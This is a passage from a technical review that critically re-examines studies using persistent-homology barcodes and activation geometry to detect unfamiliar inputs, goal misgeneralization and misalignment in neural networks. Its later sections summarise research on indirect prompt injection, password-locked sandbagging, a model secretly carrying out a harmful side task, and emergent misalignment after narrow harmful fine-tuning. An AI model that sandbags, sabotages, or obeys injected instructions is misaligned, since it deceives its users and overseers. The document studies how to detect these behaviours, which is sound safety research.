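| Fashion-MNIST | 54.9 | 86.4 |
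| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 88.2 |
| Uniform noise | 31.8 | 80.2 |
| House numbers | 27.6 | 65.8 |
| Textures | 32.6 | 57.3 |

Topological uncertainty wins every row, but it does well mainly on digits, clothes and noise, which look nothing like color photographs. On textures it is barely better than guessing. The baseline is also very weak. An AUC of 27.6 means that the network was usually more confident about house numbers than about its own kind of images. Treating high confidence as suspicious would have given 72.4 on house numbers and 67.4 on textures, better than the topological score. (Nobody could have known to reverse the score in advance, and on MNIST it would have been a mistake.)

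The same problem affects the most impressive results, which come from small networks that classify molecules. Topological uncertainty scored at least 99.8 in all four tests, but in three of them confidence scored between 1.1 and 1.7, so reversing the confidence ranking would have given over 98. The familiar and unfamiliar molecules were evidently very easy to separate. The overall size of the activations might also have been enough to separate them, since doubling every activation in a layer doubles every number in that layer's list.

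Topological uncertainty may be more useful for monitoring gradual changes. Lacombe and colleagues inverted the brightness of up to 500 of the 784 pixels in MNIST digits. As they inverted more pixels, accuracy dropped and topological uncertainty rose, while the network's confidence stayed close to 100%. They caution that the link between topological uncertainty and accuracy isn't guaranteed without further assumptions about the data.

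Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the idea to Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. For each image, they drew 30 sets of weights and measured how much the barcode varied. They then tested whether the distribution of this variation differed between two datasets. In all nine comparisons between a network's training data and a different dataset, the p-value was below 0.05, although in the text they count one of these, with a p-value of 0.026, as a failure. Comparing Fashion-MNIST with itself gave a p-value of 0.053, almost a false alarm.

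Like Datta and colleagues, Yeh and Yang compared whole datasets. They used small grayscale images, and their main networks had hidden layers of just 64 and 16 neurons. They reported no results for other detectors, and a statistical test applied directly to the pixels might also distinguish digits from clothes.

### A comparison with standard detectors

Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*. They used BERT, which is old and small by current standards, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

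BERT has 144 attention heads. For every pair of words in a text, each head computes an attention weight in each direction, which measures how much the model uses one word when it processes the other. Pollano and colleagues treated the words as points and set the distance between two words to one minus the larger of their two weights. They computed a barcode for each head and summarized it with three numbers in each dimension from H0 to H3: the persistence entropy and two measures of overall bar size. That gives 12 numbers per head, or 1,728 per text. For comparison, they also described each text by 768 activations from BERT's last layer, and they applied the same standard detectors to both descriptions.

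The familiar texts were summaries of politics and entertainment articles from HuffPost. The table shows AUCs for BERT after fine-tuning on these articles, with each text scored by its distance to the fifth-nearest familiar text.

| Unfamiliar texts | Barcode summaries | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.8 | 77.1 |
| News summaries from another source | 55.1 | 94.7 |
| HuffPost business articles | 57.0 | 88.4 |

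The Mahalanobis distance gave similar results. Barcodes were excellent at recognizing film reviews but nearly useless for other news. Pollano and colleagues examined individual texts and concluded that the barcodes reflect sentence structure, while the ordinary activations reflect meaning. The reviews that stood out most were full of strings of dots and asterisks. The ordinary activations often missed reviews because the reviews resembled entertainment news about films.

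Length may explain part of the barcodes' success. Longer texts have more H0 bars and so tend to have higher persistence entropy, and film reviews are usually much longer than news summaries. A word count would have been a useful extra baseline. The comparison still shows that topology can add something to a standard detector, though it adds the least when unfamiliar inputs look ordinary. Pollano and colleagues suggest combining the two descriptions.

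### Ranking models from familiar data

Lacombe and colleagues also used topological uncertainty to choose between models. They trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of MNIST digits, then collected images of two digits without labels and looked for a network that could classify them. The five networks with the lowest average uncertainty were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence gave a difference of 6.6 points. This method needs samples of the new data, so it can't give a warning before the shift.

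Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured models using only familiar data. Their geometric measures describe the activation clouds of different classes and how easily a flat boundary can separate those clouds. They did not use persistent homology.

Suppose we project these clouds onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions, like casting a shadow. With too few dimensions, the shadows overlap and no flat boundary separates them. Let N be the smallest number of dimensions at which separation still succeeds at least half of the time. Their theory gives

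N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

where P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius (the spread within a class relative to the size of its center) and Ψ is their utility, which lies between 0 and 1. Points that matter most for the boundary get extra weight. Utility is low if the network has squeezed out variation within classes without making them easier to separate, and it approaches zero if each class collapses to a point.

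With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11.1. Reducing D to 8 lowers N to 8.9, so the familiar classes become easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that this kind of compression can predict lower accuracy on unfamiliar classes. They trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight decays (penalties on large weights) and optimizers. All had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network, trained a new output layer on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and measured its accuracy, a procedure called linear probing. Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 were consistently more accurate in these tests, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted the results only weakly and inconsistently.

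They interpret low values as overspecialization, meaning that the network has kept only the few features its training task requires. Datta and colleagues found tight clumps where the images were familiar, but tight clumps don't necessarily mean a better network. Among networks that are equally accurate on familiar images, the most compressed ones may transfer worst.

### The 73% figure

Chou and colleagues then examined 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers predicted that one set would do better in linear probing on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars and skin lesions, if its effective dimension and utility were both clearly higher, and otherwise made no prediction.

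They report that 92 of 126 predictions (73%) were correct, compared with 37.22% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. They write that they made predictions for 15 architectures, but their results table lists 14, which fits 126 predictions at nine per architecture. The 37.22% appears to cover all 20 architectures, which would give 180 predictions, because it equals 67 out of 180 and no whole number out of 126 gives that percentage. On the 14 architectures alone, ImageNet accuracy would have been right about a third of the time, so the mismatch doesn't favor the geometric measures.

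Using ImageNet accuracy as the baseline is a bigger problem, because it always favors the newer weights, which usually transferred worse. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases (67%). The geometric measures were right in only seven more, all from Wide ResNet-50, the one architecture for which they favored the newer weights. The cases also aren't independent, since eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet. For the largest vision transformer, only one of nine predictions was correct.

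Even so, the experiment shows how misleading ImageNet accuracy can be. For one RegNet, the newer weights were 2.9 points better on ImageNet but scored 25.9% on aircraft, compared with 42.8% for the older ones. It doesn't establish that effective dimension and utility are the best measures to use instead. Other measures and pairs of measures scored between 62% and 76%, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge. One is the participation ratio, which estimates the number of directions in which a class varies from the variances alone:

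participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the cloud's i-th principal direction. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2. Chou and colleagues didn't test a barcode, so their results don't show whether one would do better than this simple calculation.

### Corrupted images

When Chou and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, fog or other damage, accuracy on clean test images was the strongest predictor of accuracy on the damaged ones, though it wasn't completely reliable. The link with compression didn't extend to this kind of shift, in which the classes stay the same.

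Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, seem to find the opposite. They report that the geometry of activations on clean images predicts accuracy on corrupted ones, and that the correlations grow stronger as the corruption gets worse. For their main measures, they build a graph for each class by connecting images whose activations are among each other's nearest neighbors, then compute two properties of the graph. These measures don't use persistent homology either.

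Spectral complexity is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. For three points connected in a row, these eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the complexity is log 2, or 0.69. Joining the two ends makes a triangle, whose nonzero eigenvalues are both 1.5, and the complexity rises to 0.81. Extra routes through a graph tend to increase its complexity.

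Ricci curvature measures how much the neighborhoods of two joined points overlap. Suppose one unit of sand is spread evenly over the neighbors of the first point and has to be rearranged so that it is spread evenly over the neighbors of the second. The work this takes is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. The curvature is 1 minus the ratio of the least possible work to the distance between the two points. It is 0 for each connection in the row of three and 0.5 for each connection in the triangle.

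Hazratian and Zia trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and saved it at regular intervals. They then correlated each measure, including barcodes and several simpler statistics, with accuracy after a distribution shift.

| Measure on familiar images | Rank correlation with accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly activations spread over directions) | 0.93 |
| Size of the activations | −0.91 |
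| Spectral complexity | −0.88 |
| Total H0 bar length | −0.70 |
| Ricci curvature | 0.68 |

The size of the activations did slightly better than spectral complexity and much better than curvature, although Hazratian and Zia conclude that their measures capture structure that norm-based measures miss. The paper also reports a smaller p-value for a correlation of −0.88 than for one of 0.93, which is impossible if both come from the same number of saved networks.

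A more basic problem is that these are snapshots of a network in training, so the correlations may just reflect training time, as in the study by Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues. In the main selection test, choosing by spectral complexity gave the best snapshot, from epoch 199, with 89.75% accuracy after the shift. Choosing by curvature gave one from epoch 60, with 71.25%. Epoch 199 was the latest that any rule picked, so keeping the final network would probably have worked too.

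Hazratian and Zia ran some good controls. When they shuffled the labels or the activations, or rewired the graphs while keeping each point's number of connections, the correlations disappeared or reversed. Their measures therefore depend on how the network arranges each class. But that arrangement also develops during training, so the controls don't rule out training time as a confounder.

The disagreement with Chou and colleagues may come from what each group compared. Hazratian and Zia compared early and late stages of training, between which clean accuracy can vary widely, and didn't test clean accuracy as a predictor. Chou and colleagues compared finished networks and found that clean accuracy was the best predictor. Both results could hold if geometry mainly reflects how far training has progressed. Hazratian and Zia could check this by computing the partial correlation between geometry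 and corrupted accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy. Until someone does, the result from Chou and colleagues is the better guide for corrupted images.

### Novelty and wrong goals

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reveal a wrong goal, because it measures how an input differs from the training data, while a wrong goal shows in what the model does with the input. A model may handle a new situation as intended. For example, the CoinRun agents that trained with varied coin positions also coped with positions that were new to them. A detector would have flagged those positions even though the agents handled them well.

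The opposite error is more serious. A competent agent with the wrong goal may do nothing unusual. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, includes a detector that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions and measures its errors. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, its runs and jumps have the same effects as in training, so this detector's error would probably stay low. A detector that examines the images might flag the coin's new position, but it would do so for any agent.

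Detectors that use a network's activations could in principle respond differently to networks with different rules. In the experiments by Lubana and colleagues, a network that relied entirely on the small box would ignore the photograph. If it were shown a photograph of a dog with the box in the position for cats, its later layers should respond much as they did to cats in training. Topological uncertainty compares an input with training inputs of the predicted class, here cats, so consistently following the wrong rule could produce a low score. A network that uses both the box and the photograph might respond more unusually and get a higher score, even though it relies less on the shortcut.

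People can still use alarms to decide when to check a model's behavior. If two goals did equally well in training, situations where they conflict must have been rare or absent there, so those situations will often be unfamiliar in some way. But the difference may be as small as the position of one coin, and someone still has to judge whether the behavior is right. In the tests by Pollano and colleagues, barcodes did worst on this kind of input, texts that looked ordinary and differed only in content.

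Rankings of models have a different weakness. Chou and colleagues suggest that low effective dimension and utility are consistent with networks relying on shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, which fails when a cow is on a beach. But they didn't test which features their networks used, and linear probing can't show this because it replaces the output layer. A network whose activations contain information about both the cow and the grass may do well with a new output layer even if its original output layer relies on the grass.

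## Do topological summaries track alignment-relevant behavior in language models?

Researchers can directly measure whether a language model refuses harmful requests, obeys an attacker or gives dangerous advice. Several groups have computed barcodes from language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The barcodes clearly change when someone attacks a model or fine-tunes it, but none of these groups used them to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar prompts. Other researchers have made such predictions for emergent misalignment, using a plain distance instead of a barcode.

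### Clean and poisoned prompts

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant may read. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, tested whether such instructions change the shape of a model's activation cloud. They used six language models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and more than 62,000 prompts. Each prompt included a retrieved text that was either clean or poisoned with an injected task. For each prompt, they recorded a layer's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). They then drew 64 samples of clean prompts and 64 of poisoned ones, with 4,096 prompts in each sample, and computed every sample's H0 and H1 barcodes.

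The researchers reduced the barcodes to 41 numbers, such as the number of bars, their average length and the persistence entropy, and dropped those that largely duplicated others. Using the remaining numbers, a simple classifier distinguished clean from poisoned samples with 100% accuracy in all six models. For comparison, the researchers trained three linear classifiers on the raw activations of one model, Mistral 7B. These were 99.5%, 88.8% and 87.0% accurate in the first layer, and all three were at least 99.5% accurate from layer 8 onwards.

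This comparison greatly favors the barcodes, because each linear classifier labeled one prompt at a time, whereas each barcode summarizes 4,096 prompts of the same kind. If a classifier is right about 87% of single prompts, a majority vote over 4,096 of them will almost never be wrong. The samples also overlap, because they contain about 524,000 prompts drawn from only 62,000 originals. Each original therefore appears about eight times on average, and most prompts in the test samples also appear in the training samples.

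Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear classifiers separate clean from poisoned prompts well, and they focus more on describing how the two differ. In all six models, poisoned samples had longer H0 bars on average. They also usually had fewer loops, which lasted longer. The mean H0 bar length was the most informative number in every layer they examined in Mistral. Datta and colleagues used the same number to recognize batches of unfamiliar images, and it rose for those batches too. The poisoned prompts contain extra tasks from several safety benchmarks, so they may be more spread out only because their texts are more varied. Adding harmless extra tasks to the clean prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the attack.

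The second attack was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models to do badly on certain questions unless the prompt contained a password. They report the same kind of difference between activations with and without the password. But the password is part of the prompt, so it could change the activations even if it had no effect on the model's performance.

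They came closest to measuring behavior with a quantity that isn't topological. For each activation, they took its nearest neighbors and computed the ratio of the neighbors' variance in all other directions to their variance in the main direction. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher than for clean prompts both when the model carried out the injected task and when it ignored it. When the model refused, the ratio was low. The ratio therefore identifies refusals but doesn't distinguish successful attacks from ones the model ignored.

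In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also found that the H1 and H2 features of attention maps from smaller models such as BERT differ between adversarial and clean inputs.

### Scores for a single response

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) proposes a score for individual responses that may contain invented statements. It treats the tokens of the prompt and the response as points, and two tokens are close if the model pays strong attention from one to the other. All prompt tokens have distance zero from each other. The score is the total length of the H0 bars, which equals the total length of the shortest set of edges that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. A high score means that the response depends only weakly on the prompt. A model with the wrong goal may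 still follow the prompt closely, so this score wouldn't necessarily detect it.

*Reasoning is topologically simple* (Kapulkin and Kershaw, 2026) studies sabotage using the text a model writes while it reasons, rather than its activations. Each word is a point, and each new sentence joins all of its words to each other. Suppose the first sentence uses "odd" and "square", the second "square" and "remainder", and the third "odd" and "remainder". The third sentence closes a loop. If the fourth sentence uses all three words, it fills the loop, which gives an H1 bar of length 1. The text's score is the total length of its H1 bars divided by the average total for shuffled versions of the text. Kapulkin and Kershaw expect good reasoning to have a low score, because it brings together ideas that it has first used in pairs.

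A DeepSeek model attempted 26 simulated office and household tasks, both with and without instructions to secretly carry out a harmful side task. The honest run had the lower score in 19 of the 26 tasks (p = 0.009), and scores averaged 0.363 for honest runs and 0.449 for sabotage runs.

However, a model with two tasks has more to write about than a model with one, even if both tasks are harmless. Subject matter also affects the score more than sabotage does. In another of their experiments, the median was 0.54 for mathematics books and 0.87 for short stories. Detecting sabotage would therefore require comparing a run's score with that of an honest run of the same task, and even that comparison gave the wrong answer in seven tasks. The model was also following explicit instructions to sabotage, so the sabotage experiment doesn't test whether the score can detect a harmful goal acquired in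 training.

### Helpful and harmless fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used the same 41 numbers to follow four models through alignment training. Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had already learned to follow instructions. TinyLlama (1.1 billion), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) were base models, which have only learned to predict text.

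They fine-tuned each model on responses that people had preferred in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. One run used the helpful responses, one the harmless responses and one a mixture. All runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. At regular intervals, they ran the same 750 prompts through the model: 250 from the helpful part of the dataset, 250 harmful prompts from the harmless part and 250 benign ones. Each group gave one activation cloud in each of five layers. The main results are for the harmful prompts in the second-to-last of these layers.

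To see how quickly the shape changes, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model). This distance pairs up bars as the bottleneck distance does, but combines the shifts of all the bars instead of taking the largest. They then calculated the share of the total movement that fell in the first third of training and compared it with the share when the checkpoints were put in random order. The share was significantly higher than in random order in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and objective. The exception was Gemma's helpful run (p = 0.12).

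An early burst of change is useful as a warning only if it comes well before the model's behavior changes. Malhotra and colleagues compared the timing of the burst with that of changes in the model's next-token predictions. In five of nine runs, the barcodes changed fastest one checkpoint (five training steps) before the predictions did. In the other four, both changed fastest at the same checkpoint.

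### What the objectives changed

The three objectives moved the barcodes in much the same direction. If we treat the 41 numbers as coordinates, we can draw an arrow from each model's starting point to its end point. The median cosines between arrows for different objectives ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. The arrows differed mainly in length, and the harmless objective usually produced the longest. The barcodes thus mostly reflect how much fine-tuning changed the model. A larger learning rate or more training might also lengthen the arrow.

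The objectives were indistinguishable in the early steps of training. Malhotra and colleagues repeated these steps with three random seeds for three of the models, and found that runs with different objectives were no further apart than one would expect if the labels were random (p = 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998).

Differences appeared towards the end of training. In Gemma, a few of the H1 numbers for the two most different objectives were one to two standard deviations apart. But there was only one full run per objective, and the researchers' statistic adds up the distances between all three runs. Swapping the objective labels doesn't change this sum, so the test can't yield a p-value. Several full runs per objective would show whether a helpful run differs more from a harmless run than from another helpful run.

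Behavior changed much less than the barcodes did. The three base models refused about 2 to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, or one or two of the 60 tested. Only Phi-3-mini's refusal rate changed noticeably, rising to between 8 and 40% depending on the objective.

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that barcodes reveal changes that coarse measures of behavior miss. But the same results would appear if the barcodes reflected changes that don't affect refusals. The study also didn't predict out-of-distribution behavior. Its prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, and it compared barcodes with behavior at the same point in training instead of using the barcodes to forecast later behavior.

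### The geometric and Gaussian controls

Malhotra and colleagues also computed three simpler measures from the same clouds: how far the center moves, the total variance and the average distance between points. All three showed the early burst but soon returned to their usual level, while the barcodes kept changing. In Gemma's harmless run, the center and variance measures had returned by about step 35. The barcodes therefore contain information that these three measures don't.

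The distance between barcodes may stay high just because of noise. A cloud drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with the same number of points and dimensions, has about 238 H1 bars, none of which reflects real structure. If the activation clouds contain many loops of this kind, small movements of the points will keep creating and destroying them, and the distance will stay high for as long as training continues. One could test this by randomly moving the points of a fixed cloud as far as they move in a late training step.

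The random cloud also has an H0 persistence entropy of about 5.07, close to the values after fine-tuning. Each barcode comes from 160 points, so its H0 entropy can be at most log 159, which is also 5.07. Both clouds are therefore close to the maximum, which leaves little room for the entropy to differ between models. Malhotra and colleagues recognize that single numbers such as this entropy are uninformative and rely on how all 41 numbers change together. But they also use the entropy to claim that fine-tuning simplifies base models and enriches the instruction-tuned one. That claim rests on small differences and only one instruction-tuned model.

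### H0 as a training signal

*Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models* (Pan, Xu and Peng, 2026) uses H0 to train a model rather than to observe it. For each batch of training examples, the method represents every prompt and reference answer as a point and connects the points with the shortest possible tree. Each edge of this tree ends an H0 bar. The method keeps only the edges that join a prompt to an answer, which the paper calls bridges.

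For example, suppose two prompts lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and two answers at 3 and 4.5. The tree has edges from 0 to 1, from 3 to 4.5 and from 1 to 3, and only the last is a bridge. The method adds a loss penalty that encourages the model to move from the prompt at 1 in the direction of the answer at 3 when it responds, even though that answer may belong to the prompt at 0.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on conversations, trying several ways of choosing the target direction. They scored the results with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

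| Target direction | Reward score | Wins against ordinary fine-tuning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 64.2 | – | 0.45 |
| Towards a random answer | 64.6 | 50.8% | 0.44 |
| Towards the prompt's own answer | 66.1 | 53.2% | 0.41 |
| Towards the nearest answer | 66.8 | 55.6% | 0.40 |
| Along an H0 bridge | 67.8 | 58.4% | 0.38 |

The H0 bridges raised the reward score by 3.6 points, but choosing the nearest answer raised it by 2.6. The one-point difference is based on a single training run per method. Pan and colleagues report that their improvements are statistically significant, but their intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs. The reward score also rose from 62.1 to 65.4 on prompts from the Anthropic dataset, which this model hadn't trained on, and Llama-3-8B improved from 61.2 to 64.1 on the original task.

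Pan and colleagues propose a second method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The standard version, which doesn't use persistent homology, encourages the difference between the two answers' activations to point in a direction that represents better answers on the topic. It raised the share of harmless answers from 90.2% to 93.5%, and a version that adds H0 reached 94.1%. A penalty based on the geometry of activations may well improve training, but most of the measured gains don't require a barcode. Pan and colleagues also didn't test whether a finished model's barcode predicts its behavior.

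### Predicting emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behavior after training on a narrow harmful dataset is called emergent misalignment. As in goal misgeneralization, the training data don't determine how the model should behave elsewhere, although here the training examples are harmful. One can therefore try to predict, before fine-tuning, which unrelated prompts will get harmful answers afterwards.

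Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to answer this with a simple distance. They took instruction-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. From real conversations with chatbots, they selected 822 prompts to which a harmful answer was possible. The prediction then takes three steps:

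1. Run the questions from the harmful dataset through the original model, record the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and average them to get a centroid.
2. Run each test prompt through the same model and record its activations at the same place.
3. Compute one minus the cosine of the angle between the prompt's activations and the centroid. The smaller this distance, the more harmful the answer should be after fine-tuning.

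They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of every answer from 0 to 100. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it averaged −0.07, so the original models didn't already answer the nearby prompts more harmfully. When the researchers instead instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08. This suggests that the harmful behavior spreads outward from the training examples and isn't just a general change of character.

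The distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If single prompts had a correlation of −0.23 and the remaining variation were independent noise, averages over 20 prompts would have a correlation of about −0.73. Li and colleagues also report the correlation at each model's best layer, and one can't identify that layer before fine-tuning, although many other layers showed the same trend.

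The researchers checked one possible confounder, how open-ended a prompt is. A request for a poem leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. They had GPT-5.4 rate the open-endedness of every prompt and compared the ratings with the distances. For insecure code, open-ended prompts had no strong tendency to be closer to the centroid, so open-endedness is unlikely to explain the result. The tendency was strong for the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, so in those the distance may partly measure open-endedness.

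The choice of distance matters too. For Gemma trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when Li and colleagues used Euclidean distance. Gemma's activations all point in nearly the same direction but vary widely in size, so Euclidean distance mostly measured differences in size. Researchers usually compute barcodes of activation clouds from Euclidean distances, as Fay and colleagues and Malhotra and colleagues did, so these barcodes could have the same problem.

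The distance did not track harmfulness when the prompt changed but kept its meaning. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end, which often changed how harmful the answers were. In six tests, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. They got correlations between 0.33 and 0.75 with a direction in activation space that they fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts. But fitting this direction requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so this method can't give a warning before fine-tuning.

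In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual prompts. They measured how strongly each prompt's activations before fine-tuning pointed along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression from these measurements to the scores after fine-tuning. The regression explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores on prompts left out of the fit. Like the fitted direction, this method needs some scores from the fine-tuned model.

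### Response length and unstable signatures

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give reasons to be cautious about this whole line of work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

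Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment in the weights. Edward Turner and colleagues had earlier reported that the path of the LoRA weights turns sharply when misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior, and it didn't recur in the later phases. The weights kept changing direction whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment is limited. Their experiments used only one model and mostly one dataset, but the repeated phases are a demanding test. Nobody seems to have applied it to barcodes. A barcode that tracks misalignment should change when the model becomes misaligned, change back when it recovers, and change again in the third phase.

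Studies also disagree about whether different misaligned models have a common direction in their activations. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that directions from Gemma and Qwen models reduce misalignment in other model families, with random and orthogonal directions as controls. Li and colleagues found the opposite effect between copies of a single model, Olmo. After training on bad medical advice, one copy gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in another copy, trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.3%.

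Misalignment is hard to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. In their tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. It also found that models learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoids the problem. If the barcode changes mostly in the first few dozen steps, as it did in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the largest changes may be over before misalignment begins.

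### What a barcode would have to add to plain distance

An activation cloud has one barcode, but predicting emergent misalignment requires a score for each prompt. One could score a test prompt by adding it to the cloud of training questions and measuring how the barcode changes. In H0, the new point first joins another component when the threshold reaches the distance to its nearest training question, a distance that is easy to compute without persistent homology.

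H1 could add more if the training questions were arranged unusually, for example on a ring. Their centroid would then be in the empty middle, and a prompt there would have distance zero from the centroid despite being unlike any training question. We could tell from a long H1 bar that the centroid is misleading. But we could also tell that the prompt is unusual from its distance to the nearest training question, so a barcode would have to outperform both distances to be useful.

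A fair comparison would score single prompts instead of groups of 20, compare prompts that are equally open-ended, and choose the layer and the summary before looking at the harmful answers. Paraphrased questions may offer the best chance to improve on distance from the centroid, because it predicted almost nothing there and even a modest correlation would beat it.

The financial datasets used by Rao and colleagues would provide a further test. Both contain the same questions, but one has safe answers and the other has risky ones, and only fine-tuning on the risky answers makes the model harmful. The centroid and barcode of the questions are the same in both datasets, so neither summary could predict which dataset is dangerous. A predictive summary would have to include the answers or the fine-tuned model's activations.

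## Could a topological summary tell two goals apart even in principle?

The shape of a network's activations may not reveal its goal, even after training. A small made-up example shows three separate reasons why, and we can use it to test the proposed workarounds.

### Red stars and blue circles

Suppose a network outputs +1 to accept a colored shape and −1 to reject it. Each input has a color (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and a shape (+1 for a star, −1 for a circle). The designers want the network to accept stars. But every star in the training data is red and every circle is blue, so a network that accepts anything red also gets a perfect training score. The maze agents trained by Koch and colleagues faced a similar choice between color and shape.

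The table shows the hidden-layer activations of three possible networks. One has two hidden neurons and encodes both features. The other two have one hidden neuron each, which encodes either color or shape.

| Input | In training? | Both features | Color only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red star | yes | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | no | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Blue star | no | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
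| Blue circle | yes | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

The last set of weights, called the readout, turns these activations into the output.

### One square, two goals

In the network that encodes both features, the four inputs lie at the corners of a square with side 2, whose barcode has three H0 bars of length 2 and one loop. The network accepts red things if the readout copies the first neuron and stars if it copies the second. The hidden activations are the same in both cases, so the barcode is too. No other summary of this layer could tell the two goals apart either, because only the readout differs.

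The barcode can also change while the goal stays the same. Suppose we multiply the color neuron's activation by ten and divide its readout weight by ten. The output is the same for every input, but the square becomes a 20 by 2 rectangle. Its finite H0 bars have lengths 2, 2 and 20, and its loop lasts only from 20 to 20.1.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived equations for every set of weights that minimizes the training error in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. Most of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. They also trained a ReLU network on MNIST and then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted as a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

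In the network with the stretched rectangle, the readout may use only shape, even though color accounts for 99% of the variance in the hidden layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network output both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The share of variance a feature explains is therefore a poor guide to how much the network uses it.

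### Two networks, one set of points

The other two networks in the table do differ in their hidden layers. One puts both red inputs at 1 and both blue inputs at −1, while the other puts both stars at 1 and both circles at −1. But each has two points at 1 and two at −1, so both barcodes have one finite H0 bar of length 2, plus two of length zero, which programs usually leave out. The barcodes are identical even though the inputs include the two kinds on which the networks disagree.

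The general reason is that a barcode depends only on the distances between points, not on which input produced which point. If we exchange the names "red circle" and "blue star", the distances in the color network become the distances in the shape network. Computing a barcode doesn't use these names, so both networks have the same barcode.

A more detailed barcode would not help. A cloud of 150 points has 11,175 pairwise distances, and its finite H0 bars record only 149 of them. Bars in higher dimensions record more. Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* that the full set of barcodes sometimes determines a cloud up to rotations, reflections and shifts. This holds for typical clouds if fixing the distances at which bars begin or end is enough to hold the points rigidly in place. Even then, we would recover the arrangement of the points but not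 learn which one is the red circle.

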